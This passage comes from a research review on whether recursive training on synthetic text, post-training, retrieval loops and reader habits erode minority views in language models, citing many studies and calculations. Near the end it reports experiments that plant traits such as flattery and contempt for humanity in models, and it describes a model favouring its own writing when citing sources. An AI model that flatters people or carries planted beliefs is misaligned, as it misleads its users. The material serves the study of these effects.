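|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's text only | 0.2% | practically 0 | 0 |
| All old text plus an equal synthetic batch each time | 6.3% | 3.5% | 0 |
| 90% latest model's text, 10% fresh human text | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In this model, the view's final share depends heavily on the proportion of fresh text. It settles at about 0.2% with 1% fresh text and at about 8.2% with 50%. Keeping all old text as well makes the decline much slower but does not change where it ends. If 10% of every new batch is human, the view's share still falls towards 2.5%. Rarer views do worse. With 10% fresh text, a view that takes up 1% of human writing settles at 0.18%, less than a fifth of its original share.

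These numbers depend on the simplifications already described, especially that temperature acts on whole views. They also depend on the assumption that people keep writing in favour of the view at the same rate, whatever they read.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, proved a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each generation trains on a fixed proportion of fresh real data mixed with the previous model's output. The distortion comes from stopping just before all the noise is gone, which slightly blurs the distribution. Over many generations, the model's distribution converges to a single limit that still differs from the real data. With 10% fresh data, this limit is a blend of copies of the real distribution that have been blurred ten times on average. Fine structure, including the tails,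 weakens much more than coarse features such as the average.

*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu et al., 2025) likewise proves that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in one transformer setting. However, Khelifa and colleagues show that a loop can converge and still permanently under-represent rare content.

### What average error leaves out

Whether accumulation "avoids model collapse" depends on the definition of collapse, and Schaeffer and colleagues collected eight. Three define it by average error on real data: the error rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four define it by the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of content vanish or blend together, the tails disappear, or the model invents content unlike anything in the original data. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, so that extra data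 improves the model less than it used to.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues retrained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

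The theorems and language-model experiments on accumulation concern average error, which is a poor measure of how well minority views survive. Suppose that 0.1% of the tokens in a test set belong to rare arguments, and that a new model gives each of those tokens a twentieth of the probability the previous model did. The loss on those tokens rises by 3, but the average loss rises by only 0.003, for example from 1.820 to 1.823. In the TinyStories experiment, rounding would hide a change that small, and the improvement from extra training data would be more than twenty times as large.

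Schaeffer and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has connected the definitions that are not about average error to the choice between replacement and accumulation.

They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. But they do expect losses, including whole clusters of content as well as tail data, and they warn that subgroups often suffer disproportionate harm.

They calculate that if the copying model holds for the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is persuasive for language as a whole, but a rare argument can disappear long before then without noticeably reducing overall variety.

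### Limits even when old text stays

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the case for accumulation, because an error that levels off is still bounded. Accumulation can keep a model from getting steadily worse even if synthetic data keeps it from getting better. But a model that stops improving may miss rare material, which is often the last thing a model learns.

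The guarantees for accumulation also rest on assumptions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied accumulation in a general statistical setting, and their main result requires the number of samples to grow with the number of generations. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir for the point that avoiding collapse requires regularity conditions (technical assumptions about the problem) even when all old data is kept.

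Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied what happens when developers keep all old data and add some fresh human data every round, starting with the task of estimating an average. If at most half of each new batch is synthetic, the variance of the estimate shrinks at about the same rate as with human data alone, so it halves when the number of rounds doubles. If 90% is synthetic, halving the variance eventually requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32.

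Their result on classification is less encouraging for rare content. A learner sorts cases into two classes, and one kind of case is so rare that the first dataset has a 37% chance of not containing it. If it is missing, the learner has to guess its class. If the guess is wrong, later examples of the case carry either the correct label, from a person, or the learner's own wrong label. Under empirical risk minimisation, the standard method of choosing the rule that fits the most training examples, the learner gives the case whichever label it has carried most often so far.

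When more than half of new labels are synthetic, wrong labels tend to accumulate faster than correct ones. If the synthetic proportion is α, the chance that the correct labels never catch up is 2α − 1, which is 20% when α is 60% and 80% when α is 90%. Accumulating data makes this harder to fix because the learner also keeps its old mistakes.

Amin and colleagues constructed this example to show that the standard method can fail, so it doesn't show how often the method fails in practice. The example also concerns correct and incorrect labels, whereas a model can report several opinions at once. It applies best to a rare exception to a common rule, where a model that missed the exception would fill the corpus with the usual answer.

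They also found a training method that recovers from the error for any α below 1. It compares each new label with what the previous model would have predicted. Any label that differs must have come from a person, so the learner can use it to find its mistakes. The method requires access to the previous model, and its proof assumes a known proportion of synthetic data and ignores how much computation the method needs. Even so, it shows that the data contained the information needed to correct the error, but the standard method didn't use it.

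Zhang and Chen found a related limit in systems that select input variables before fitting a model. Labels from earlier models can distort the ranking of variables until a relevant one is dropped, and later steps cannot use it. Accumulating data prevents this only if relevant variables still rank above irrelevant ones in the pooled data. A larger pool makes the estimated ranking more precise but cannot correct one that has already reversed. Zhang and Chen worked with simulations and gene-expression data, so the connection to minority views is an analogy, though a close one when developers let a model choose which documents to keep.

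### Several models instead of one

The standard experiments are also unrealistic because they follow one model in isolation. Text on the web comes from many models, and each might preserve something that the others lose. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. They divided a fixed 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text at random among the models in a group and fine-tuned each on its part. They then pooled and shuffled the models' output, divided it equally among them for the next round, and continued for ten rounds.

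A single model had the lowest perplexity at first, because it alone was trained on all the human text, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 began with high perplexity and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four did best with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. With a version of OPT almost three times as large, a group of 16 did best. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original Wikipedia text in every round helped the single model most, but the pattern remained similar.

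Part of the benefit may come from the experimental design, because each model in a group of 16 trains on a sixteenth of the text and so takes in less degraded material per round. Hodel and West report that in further tests, neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the result. The main experiments also used beam search, which exaggerates collapse.

Hodel and West's models differed only in which random slice of Wikipedia they had seen, and were measured by their average perplexity on other Wikipedia text. No model specialised in a dissenting community's writing, and Hodel and West did not check whether rare claims survived. Their experiment supports the idea that a varied set of models degrades more slowly than a single one, but we can only guess whether that variety protects minority opinions.

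Vu and colleagues found that exchanging text also has a drawback. They trained one model on science questions and another on school mathematics problems, and both on a shared collection of books. In each of 15 generations, half the training data came from these original sources and half from the two models' latest output. With Llama 3.2 models of 1 billion parameters, each model improved on the other's subject. The science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Performance on their own subjects barely changed.

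But their answers also became more alike. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the similarity of their answers rose from 0.73 to 0.88 in science and from 0.88 to 0.93 in mathematics. When the models were trained without synthetic text, similarity fell in both subjects. A view that only one company's model had learned might therefore spread to the others, but the differences between models, which slowed the decline in Hodel and West's experiment, might gradually shrink.

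## The case that views narrow without recursive training

Even if developers keep old text in the corpus, a minority view can still disappear from the answers people read. Suppose a developer trains a model once, only on human writing, and 10% of the documents on street lighting argue for turning the lamps off at midnight. About 10% of the texts the base model generates on the subject will argue for this too, but the assistant the developer builds from that model may never mention the idea.

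Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) argue in *Narrowing the Horizon* that, of the many proposed causes of this narrowing, post-training has the most consistent support. They also tested which ideas it removes. Retrieval and readers' habits could narrow views further, again without retraining.

### Climate solutions before and after post-training

For each of eight families of open models, such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, Peter and colleagues compared the base model with two post-trained versions, one about the same size (around 8 billion parameters) and one several times larger. They added four fast, cheap models from leading developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) and ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about the climate.

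Every model answered 64 versions of one question, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. One version was "In a sentence, describe the best concrete solution to resolve the climate crisis." Base models instead received the start of a sentence to complete. Peter and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to extract key terms from the 92,800 answers. They sorted a sample of 12,000 terms into 48 topics, partly by hand, and had software assign the rest. In a manual check, almost nine in ten of the software's assignments were right.

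For each topic, they then estimated how post-training changes the probability *p* that an answer mentions it. They treated the number of mentions in 50 answers as binomial, with

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = baseline + effect of post-training + effect of model family + effect of prompt wording.

The last two terms account for families and wordings that favour a topic anyway. The effect of post-training was estimated separately for the smaller and larger versions.

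For renewable energy, the effect in the larger post-trained models was 3.8, which multiplies the odds of a mention by e^3.8, or about 45. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that figure applies to the odds, not the probability. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the larger post-trained model would mention it in about 92%, which is less than five times as often.

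Alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches such as collective action became much rarer in the answers. The odds of mentioning nuclear energy fell to about a seventh of their earlier level. In one example, the answer from the base version of OLMo 3 was that economic growth is bad for the climate and the economic system has to change, while the answer from the post-trained version was to construct a reinforced concrete building. All 64 prompts contain the word "concrete", and some models' answers evidently treated it as the building material. Part of the shift towards technical answers may therefore be due to this misreading.

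The four leading models mostly showed the same pattern, often more strongly, but they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the other post-trained models did. The drop in mentions of nuclear power is therefore not an inevitable result of post-training, and probably depends on choices that differ between developers.

Peter and colleagues also tried to restore the missing topics. They asked the leading models to list 15 ideas, revise the list so that the ideas differed as much as possible, and only then answer the original question. This made the answers more varied and renewable energy less dominant, but alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches still hardly ever appeared, and clean transport became less prominent. ClimateGPT stayed closest to the base models, but it also neglected alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues conclude that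 pluralism requires specialised models, but one such model is weak evidence for that conclusion.

They repeated the main comparison with questions about poverty and homelessness. Post-training multiplied the odds of mentioning universal basic income by about 27 and job retraining by about 11. It divided the odds of mentioning landlord reform by about 22 and pension reform by about 27. Universal basic income is not a cautious proposal, so post-training does not simply replace radical ideas with moderate ones.

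These results concern which topics models raise, rather than which positions they defend. They also don't show that the topics the assistants raised less often were rare in human writing, because Peter and colleagues compared the assistants with base models, not with the training corpus. (They cite a comparison of 27 models by Wright and colleagues, who found fewer distinct claims in the models' answers than in basic web searches.) Finally, every prompt asked for a single best solution in one sentence, so a topic missing from the answers may well appear when someone asks for alternatives.

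### Why post-training favours typical answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Then, in preference training, people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that answers would narrow even if this procedure worked perfectly, because people favour familiar text, which is easier to process and seems truer.

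Zhang and colleagues analysed HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, using two large base models to measure how probable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may also be more probable.

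To see what the bias does, write an answer's reward as

reward = true quality + α log *p*,

where *p* is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Preference training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(reward/β). Substituting the reward gives a new probability proportional to

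*p*^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β).

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves the base probability raised to a power above 1, the same change that a low sampling temperature makes. A rarer answer can still gain probability, but only if raters think it is better by enough to outweigh the bias.

Suppose the power is 2 and, as in the earlier calculations, it acts on whole views. One round of post-training would reduce a view with a 10% share, or odds of 1 to 9, to odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. Recursive training at a temperature of 0.9 would take between six and seven generations to produce the same drop. The power depends on β, which developers choose, so 2 is only an illustration.

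Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems. They scored the poems' diversity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A higher score means the poems are less similar. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%. The score roughly halved at each stage, including supervised fine-tuning, which came before the model had learned anything from people's preferences.

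Researchers disagree about how much each training stage contributes to the loss. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu that found the loss in preference training and not in supervised fine-tuning. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA produced answers that all had the same meaning. However, TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so developers often want a single answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow or widen the range of answers, and that some models gave more varied answers than the data they were supposed to match. Narrowing is common after post-training, but its extent and the stage at which it occurs depend on the model and the data.

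### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give similar answers, so readers who consult several assistants recover less variety than they would if each assistant narrowed in its own direction. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what real chatbot users had asked, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models at a temperature of 1. They then compared the answers' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, using a measure on which 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word when asked to write one for a social media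 page about success.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, though they note that this is not a matched comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using answers from 43 of the original models and only pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs already had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the original figure reflects the answers' shared subject and format.

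Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit.

The rarer metaphors in this test are more informative about minority views. Of the 37 different metaphors the models produced, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several. Five of the 15 models gave most of these lists. Readers may therefore see the unusual metaphors only if an assistant gives a list instead of a single answer.

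Jiang and colleagues do not know why different models converge. Part of the reason may be the automatic scorers that developers use in place of human raters. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer, and found that scorers agreed with the average human rating much less when answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. A scorer that ranks one of two equally good answers higher will teach the model to favour it, and models trained with similar scorers could end up favouring the same one. But Jiang and colleagues also suggest that synthetic text may have contaminated the training data, in which case recursive training would explain some of the similarity between models.

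### When a model retrieves its own writing

Retrieval might seem to counteract post-training, but the retrieved documents can include text that the same model wrote. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this loop without changing any model's weights. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

Druck and Smith began each simulation with a question and real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering it. A language model wrote ten answers from these pages, then expanded one or more of them into online articles. The articles were added to the original pages or replaced them, and the model answered the question again. The 1,019 questions included requests for lists, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and requests for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith counted a list question as collapsed when all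 ten answers contained exactly the same items, and an advice question as collapsed when every pair of answers they checked had the same meaning in different words.

Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table gives the percentage of questions that had collapsed at the start and at the end.

| How the model's articles enter | Model | List questions, start | List questions, end | Advice questions, start | Advice questions, end |
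|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They replace every page each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| They replace one page each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| They replace one page each round | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| They replace one page each round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
| They compete with the original pages in a search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
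| They compete with the original pages in a search | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

The search version is the most realistic. When Druck and Smith added no articles by the model, the answers did not collapse.

After GPT-5.2 Chat replaced just one page with its own writing, 23% of list questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after it replaced every page. The model cited its own articles disproportionately often, at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 7.4% for original pages by people and 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as machine-written.

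The model's articles answered the question more directly than most web pages. But after controlling for eight ratings of quality, Druck and Smith found that a page's citation rate was still 26 percentage points higher if the model had written it. Machine authorship in general made no difference. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own text, but can't tell whether the style or the content is responsible.

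Items that only a few of the first answers mentioned usually disappeared. Items that every first answer mentioned disappeared less often, but 7% to 10% of them still did. The video game *Half-Life*, for example, appeared in all ten first answers about the best games of all time and in none by the tenth round. When Druck and Smith ran one question nine times, different items survived each time, as one would expect from drift when the model works from only about ten documents or passages.

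Collapse here means that the answers become identical, though not necessarily one-sided. A collapsed answer can still list ten games, and a game that appeared in half of the first answers may end up in all of them. The simulations assume that people publish the model's answers, that search tools find them, and that nobody publishes anything new. Druck and Smith do not claim to show that such collapse is already happening. Their questions were about topics such as restaurants and careers, so it is unclear whether a disputed position would disappear from the answers as easily as a restaurant.

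### Readers who settle for the cheap answer

People can still go to the original sources, but they may not bother when a summary takes less effort. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates this choice. It models the truth as a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 simulated people chooses to buy a sample from the full distribution, buy a cheaper one from an AI system, or buy nothing. The AI's samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than 40% of the distribution.

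In the model, public knowledge is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples. People earn more the more their sample moves this curve toward the truth. The system can therefore correct itself, because knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes rarer, and people who notice this can return to the full sources. They estimate the value of each kind of sample from the payoffs of earlier rounds and update these estimates gradually. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over and treats the current public knowledge as the full range of knowledge.

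Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as samples from the full distribution, and 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper. Peterson reports the second gap as 2.3 times as large as the first.

That number depends on assumptions Peterson chose for illustration rather than estimated from data. If the AI's samples extend to two standard deviations, so that only very unusual knowledge is missing, the effect is minimal. People also do better when they learn faster what rare knowledge is worth. Without new generations of people, the tails become thinner but the loss does not keep growing. The collapse Peterson describes therefore worsens through a kind of recursion, in which people rather than models learn from a narrowed record.

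Peterson also gives a small example of what an easily obtained AI answer can leave out. Two language models each listed twenty languages 100 times. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages (about 72 million) than speak Italian (about 68 million). The lists probably reflected how often people write about each language.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a later economic paper, models how AI advice affects the effort people put into learning. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. If an AI agent's advice is good enough, they make less effort and shared knowledge shrinks. According to MIT's summary, there can be a tipping point below which effort and shared knowledge decline together. This matters most for evidence like the parish tally, which exists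 only because somebody took the trouble to collect it.

Critics doubt that such a decline is inevitable. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people cut their effort when AI advice improves, which nobody measured for the model. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is hard to defend now that AI systems prove major theorems. Le describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI system that tracked the average of the population. Easy copying brought the population no lasting benefit unless people could override the AI and learn for themselves when its advice failed.

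### How these causes combine with recursion

People who worry about recursive training can accept all of this and reply that it strengthens their case, because narrowed answers end up online and some become training text. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that how people adopt and reuse machine-written language does not depend on retraining, but determines what future corpora contain.

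Zhang and colleagues measured one such effect in mathematics. They had two models each write 1,000 competition problems, then trained smaller models on the problems, with solutions written by another model. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three tests. Training on problems from ordinary prompts lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from a prompt designed to elicit more variety raised it to as much as 37.5%. Narrow output can therefore be worse training data within one generation, although mathematics scores do not show what would happen to opinions.

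For opinions, a rough calculation has to do. Suppose again that post-training squares the odds of a view that takes up 10% of human writing. If developers train every new model on human text alone, each assistant offers the view in 1.2% of its answers, and the figure never gets worse. Now suppose that half of each new corpus comes from the latest assistant. The view's share of the next corpus is

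0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.2% = 5.6%,

and post-training reduces this to about 0.35% of the next assistant's answers. Over further generations the view settles at 5.1% of the corpus and 0.3% of the answers.

In this example, post-training alone cuts the view's share of answers to about an eighth, and recursion cuts it to a quarter of that. Removing all machine-written text from the corpus would bring the share back to 1.2%, still far below the view's share among human writers. Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes people keep writing in favour of the view at the same rate, which Peterson's simulation gives some reason to doubt.

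## Do opinions disappear the way rare words do?

The calculations so far treat a view like a word, as a unit that a model either copies or drops. A few experiments come closer to real opinions by training models on their own output for several generations and tracking political slant, planted beliefs or stereotypes about jobs. Some opinions fade in these experiments, but their rarity doesn't predict well which ones. The model's leanings before this training seem to matter more. None of the experiments tracks a rare argument or a rare piece of evidence, although those should be the most vulnerable to drift.

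### Wording, grammar and meaning

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety in wording, sentence structure and meaning separately, so their results in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* are a useful baseline. They fine-tuned OPT-350m, a larger relative of the model in the *Nature* experiment, to summarise news, complete scientific abstracts and write stories. Each of six generations started from a fresh copy of the base model, and each one after the first trained only on the previous generation's output. The table shows the results for stories, where variety fell fastest. Higher numbers mean more variety.

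| Variety in | Human stories | First model's stories | Sixth model's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2.23 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Three-word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Variety in words fell by 62% with the first model, which was trained on human stories, before any model had been trained on AI-generated text. The next five generations removed only another 27% of what was left. Variety in sentence structure fell by just 13% at first, but training on AI-generated text then removed more than half of the rest.

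Variety in meaning hardly changed, and Guo and colleagues conclude that synthetic text affects the form of writing more than its content. But they measured variety as the average distance between sentence embeddings, and stories about dragons, divorces and spaceships will score well whatever opinions they express. Embeddings also often place a sentence close to its own negation, so documents that all favour lighting villages through the night could score about as well as a mixture of opinions. Incoherence may even raise the score, and the sentences in later stories did fit together less well. The result shows that the models kept writing about many different things, but not whether their texts still expressed different opinions about any of them.

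In one variation on the story experiment, each generation's training data also included human stories that no earlier model had been trained on, but this barely slowed the decline in variety of wording and structure. In another, discarding the fifth of the synthetic stories with the worst grammar sped up the decline considerably, probably because a filter for acceptable sentences favours ordinary ones.

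### Senators' tweets over twenty generations

The most direct evidence on opinions comes from Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025). In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, they split about 95,000 tweets that US senators posted in 2021 into left-wing and right-wing sets. They then built five starting corpora, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets from the left-wing set.

Each chain ran for 20 generations. In each generation, a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters trained on several thousand tweets and wrote new ones. These joined a growing pool along with newly sampled human tweets, and the next model trained on a random selection from the pool. This design is more realistic than most because it combines accumulation with fresh human text. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated samples of 250 generated tweets on a scale from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral.

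Kovač and colleagues sorted the generated tweets into eight bins by rating. Over the generations, extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets roughly held their share. The proportion of non-political tweets rose only slightly, so the models hadn't simply stopped writing about politics.

The change in the tweets' average political leaning depended on the corpus a chain started from. Chains that started from a corpus far to the left or right produced increasingly mild tweets. A moderately left-wing corpus led to tweets further to the left, and a moderately right-wing one led to tweets that were left of neutral on average.

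Kovač and colleagues suggest that two tendencies interact, one towards neutral content and one towards the left. An invented rule shows how this could produce all three outcomes. Suppose a chain halves a corpus's distance from 50 and then shifts it 5 points to the left:

| Average rating at the start | Average rating at the end | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27.5 | reduced |
| 45 | 42.5 | amplified |
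| 55 | 47.5 | reversed |
| 85 | 62.5 | reduced |

Every corpus moves towards the same point, a rating of 40 in this example, and only its starting position determines whether the change looks like amplification. Under a rule like this, a rare opinion close to that point could become more common while a common one far from it became rarer. Drift can't explain such a pattern, because it has no preferred direction. Sharpening might explain part of it, because although the experiment used a high temperature of 1.5, the software also discarded every token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one, which could easily remove the wording that makes a tweet extreme.

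The pretrained models are another likely source of the pull. Every generation started from a fresh base model, so any leaning in these models entered the chain 20 times. Chains that used only one of the four base models ended with similar leanings, although Falcon3 leaned slightly more to the left than the others and Llama 3.2 slightly less. The rating model may also have a leaning, in which case its "neutral" ratings partly reflect that leaning.

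The decline of extreme tweets may not reflect a loss of minority views, because extreme views can be common. In a corpus drawn entirely from one party's more combative members, radical tweets might be the norm. The bins also describe a tweet's general slant, so they can't distinguish a senator's unusual argument about farm subsidies from the party line on the same subject. And 250 tweets are too few to reveal much about rare positions. If a position still appeared in 1% of everything a model wrote, a sample of that size would have an 8% chance of containing no example of it. For a position that appeared in 0.1%, the chance would be 78%.

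### An older result in the opposite direction

In the GPT-2 experiment that Jarvis and colleagues cite, the model's output shifted to the political right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote each article by continuing it in blocks of 64 tokens, and they trained the next generation only on the rewritten versions. They measured the political slant of the results with a classifier trained on other articles from the same collection.

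Before any fine-tuning, 47.9% of GPT-2's continuations were centrist and 46.8% were right-leaning, so about 5% were left-leaning. After fine-tuning on the balanced human articles, 53.7% of its output was right-leaning, and that share rose to 67.6% by generation 6 before levelling off. The centrist share stayed at roughly 35% over these generations, so very little of the text can have been left-leaning at the peak.

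Left-leaning articles made up a third of the corpus, but left-leaning text was already rare in GPT-2's output before the loop began. This is consistent with the experiment on senators' tweets, where the models also seemed to return to their own default position. It suggests that a view's share of the base model's output may be a better predictor of whether the view survives than its share of the training text, although two experiments are limited evidence.

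Deterministic text generation probably made the shift more severe. GPT-2 always produced the same continuation for the same text, so a slant that would have appeared in one out of ten random samples might never have appeared. Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) links the amount of bias amplification to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution, which deterministic outputs do not.

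In one example, an article from a left-leaning source explained why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration. Over the generations, the synthetic versions increasingly presented his policies as strong and effective. Counting articles about immigration would not have revealed this reversal, because the topic stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues also revised their findings on remedies. In the first version of their paper, they reported that preserving some real articles or accumulating all the data controlled both the political shift and the general decline in quality. In the later version, preserving real articles worked when the chain began with the balanced corpus but failed to stop the political shift when it began with centrist articles alone. They also found that mostly different neurons in GPT-2 tracked the two problems. That evidence is correlational, but even without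 it, a remedy that keeps the prose readable may not keep the opinions balanced.

The later generations wrote repetitive text that the classifier had not been trained to judge, and GPT-2 is an old model. The result is therefore weak evidence of the direction or size of the shift in current models.

### How much synthetic text, and on which part of the web

In other chains, Kovač and colleagues varied the proportion of synthetic text among the new posts added each generation. They used ordinary tweets and measured quality and variety in meaning, not political slant. When one new post in 16 was synthetic, almost nothing changed over 20 generations. The losses were larger at one in eight and larger still at one in four, but stopped increasing at about one in two.

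For Wikipedia paragraphs, the biggest losses came at intermediate proportions of synthetic text. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn most readily from text that resembles their own output. A model trained on a mixed corpus might then learn mainly from the synthetic part, which would give it less material to learn from than a fully synthetic corpus. A toy simulation reproduced the pattern when they built in this preference and left the items the model preferred out of the human data, but this shows only that the explanation is possible. If real models behave this way, a corpus that is half human could protect minority views less than that proportion suggests.

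Kovač and colleagues divided tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Where the effects were statistically significant, clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more, while those with more varied meanings tended to deteriorate less. This is a correlation across clusters, but it is a fairly direct reason not to use variety of words to measure variety of ideas.

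They then trained models on mixtures of all three sources, with separate instructions to write a tweet, a Reddit post or a Wikipedia paragraph, and tested whether the properties of one source affected the output for another. Comparing six properties of each source with two outcomes for each source gives 108 possible relationships, 36 within a source and 72 between sources. Of the 21 that were statistically significant, 18 were within a source and three were between sources. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results among the 72 between sources.

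Different parts of the web may therefore lose variety largely independently of each other. A view could disappear from machine-written forum posts but remain in encyclopaedia-style text, and a careful Wikipedia article about dark villages might do little to preserve the idea elsewhere. However, the instructions specified which kind of text the model should write. An ordinary question to an assistant does not, so the model may draw on several sources at once.

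### Beliefs planted in a model

Political slant was present in the models from the start, but Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted new traits and checked whether they survived. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The seven traits included superstitious optimism, flattery, a mystical tone they called bliss, contempt for humanity, and pessimism about the share price of the chip company Nvidia. The pessimism about Nvidia is probably the closest to an ordinary minority opinion.

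The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of texts that displayed the trait. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on texts this model wrote, and repeated the process with each new model, so only text passed from one cycle to the next. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait and the coherence of the answers from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, at the fourth cycle or later, the trait was at least 15 points stronger than in the first fine-tuned model.

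Amplification was rare, occurring in 12 of 270 trials in which base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote and learned from free-form documents. In the other trials, the trait stayed about the same or weakened.

In chat models, superstitious optimism grew when the starting set contained 24 examples and the model wrote 30 or 40 new ones per cycle. With 26 starting examples, the optimism fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues tried to reproduce the increase ten times with different random seeds and failed every time. They reproduced increases in flattery in five of ten attempts, but never when they also retrained the first model.

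Roe and colleagues regard this as good news, because they were worried that harmful traits might keep growing. For minority views the result is mixed. One of the two usual outcomes was decay, in which the model lost its unusual belief within six cycles. The process that removes a planted contempt for humanity could also remove a planted but correct doubt about a popular stock.

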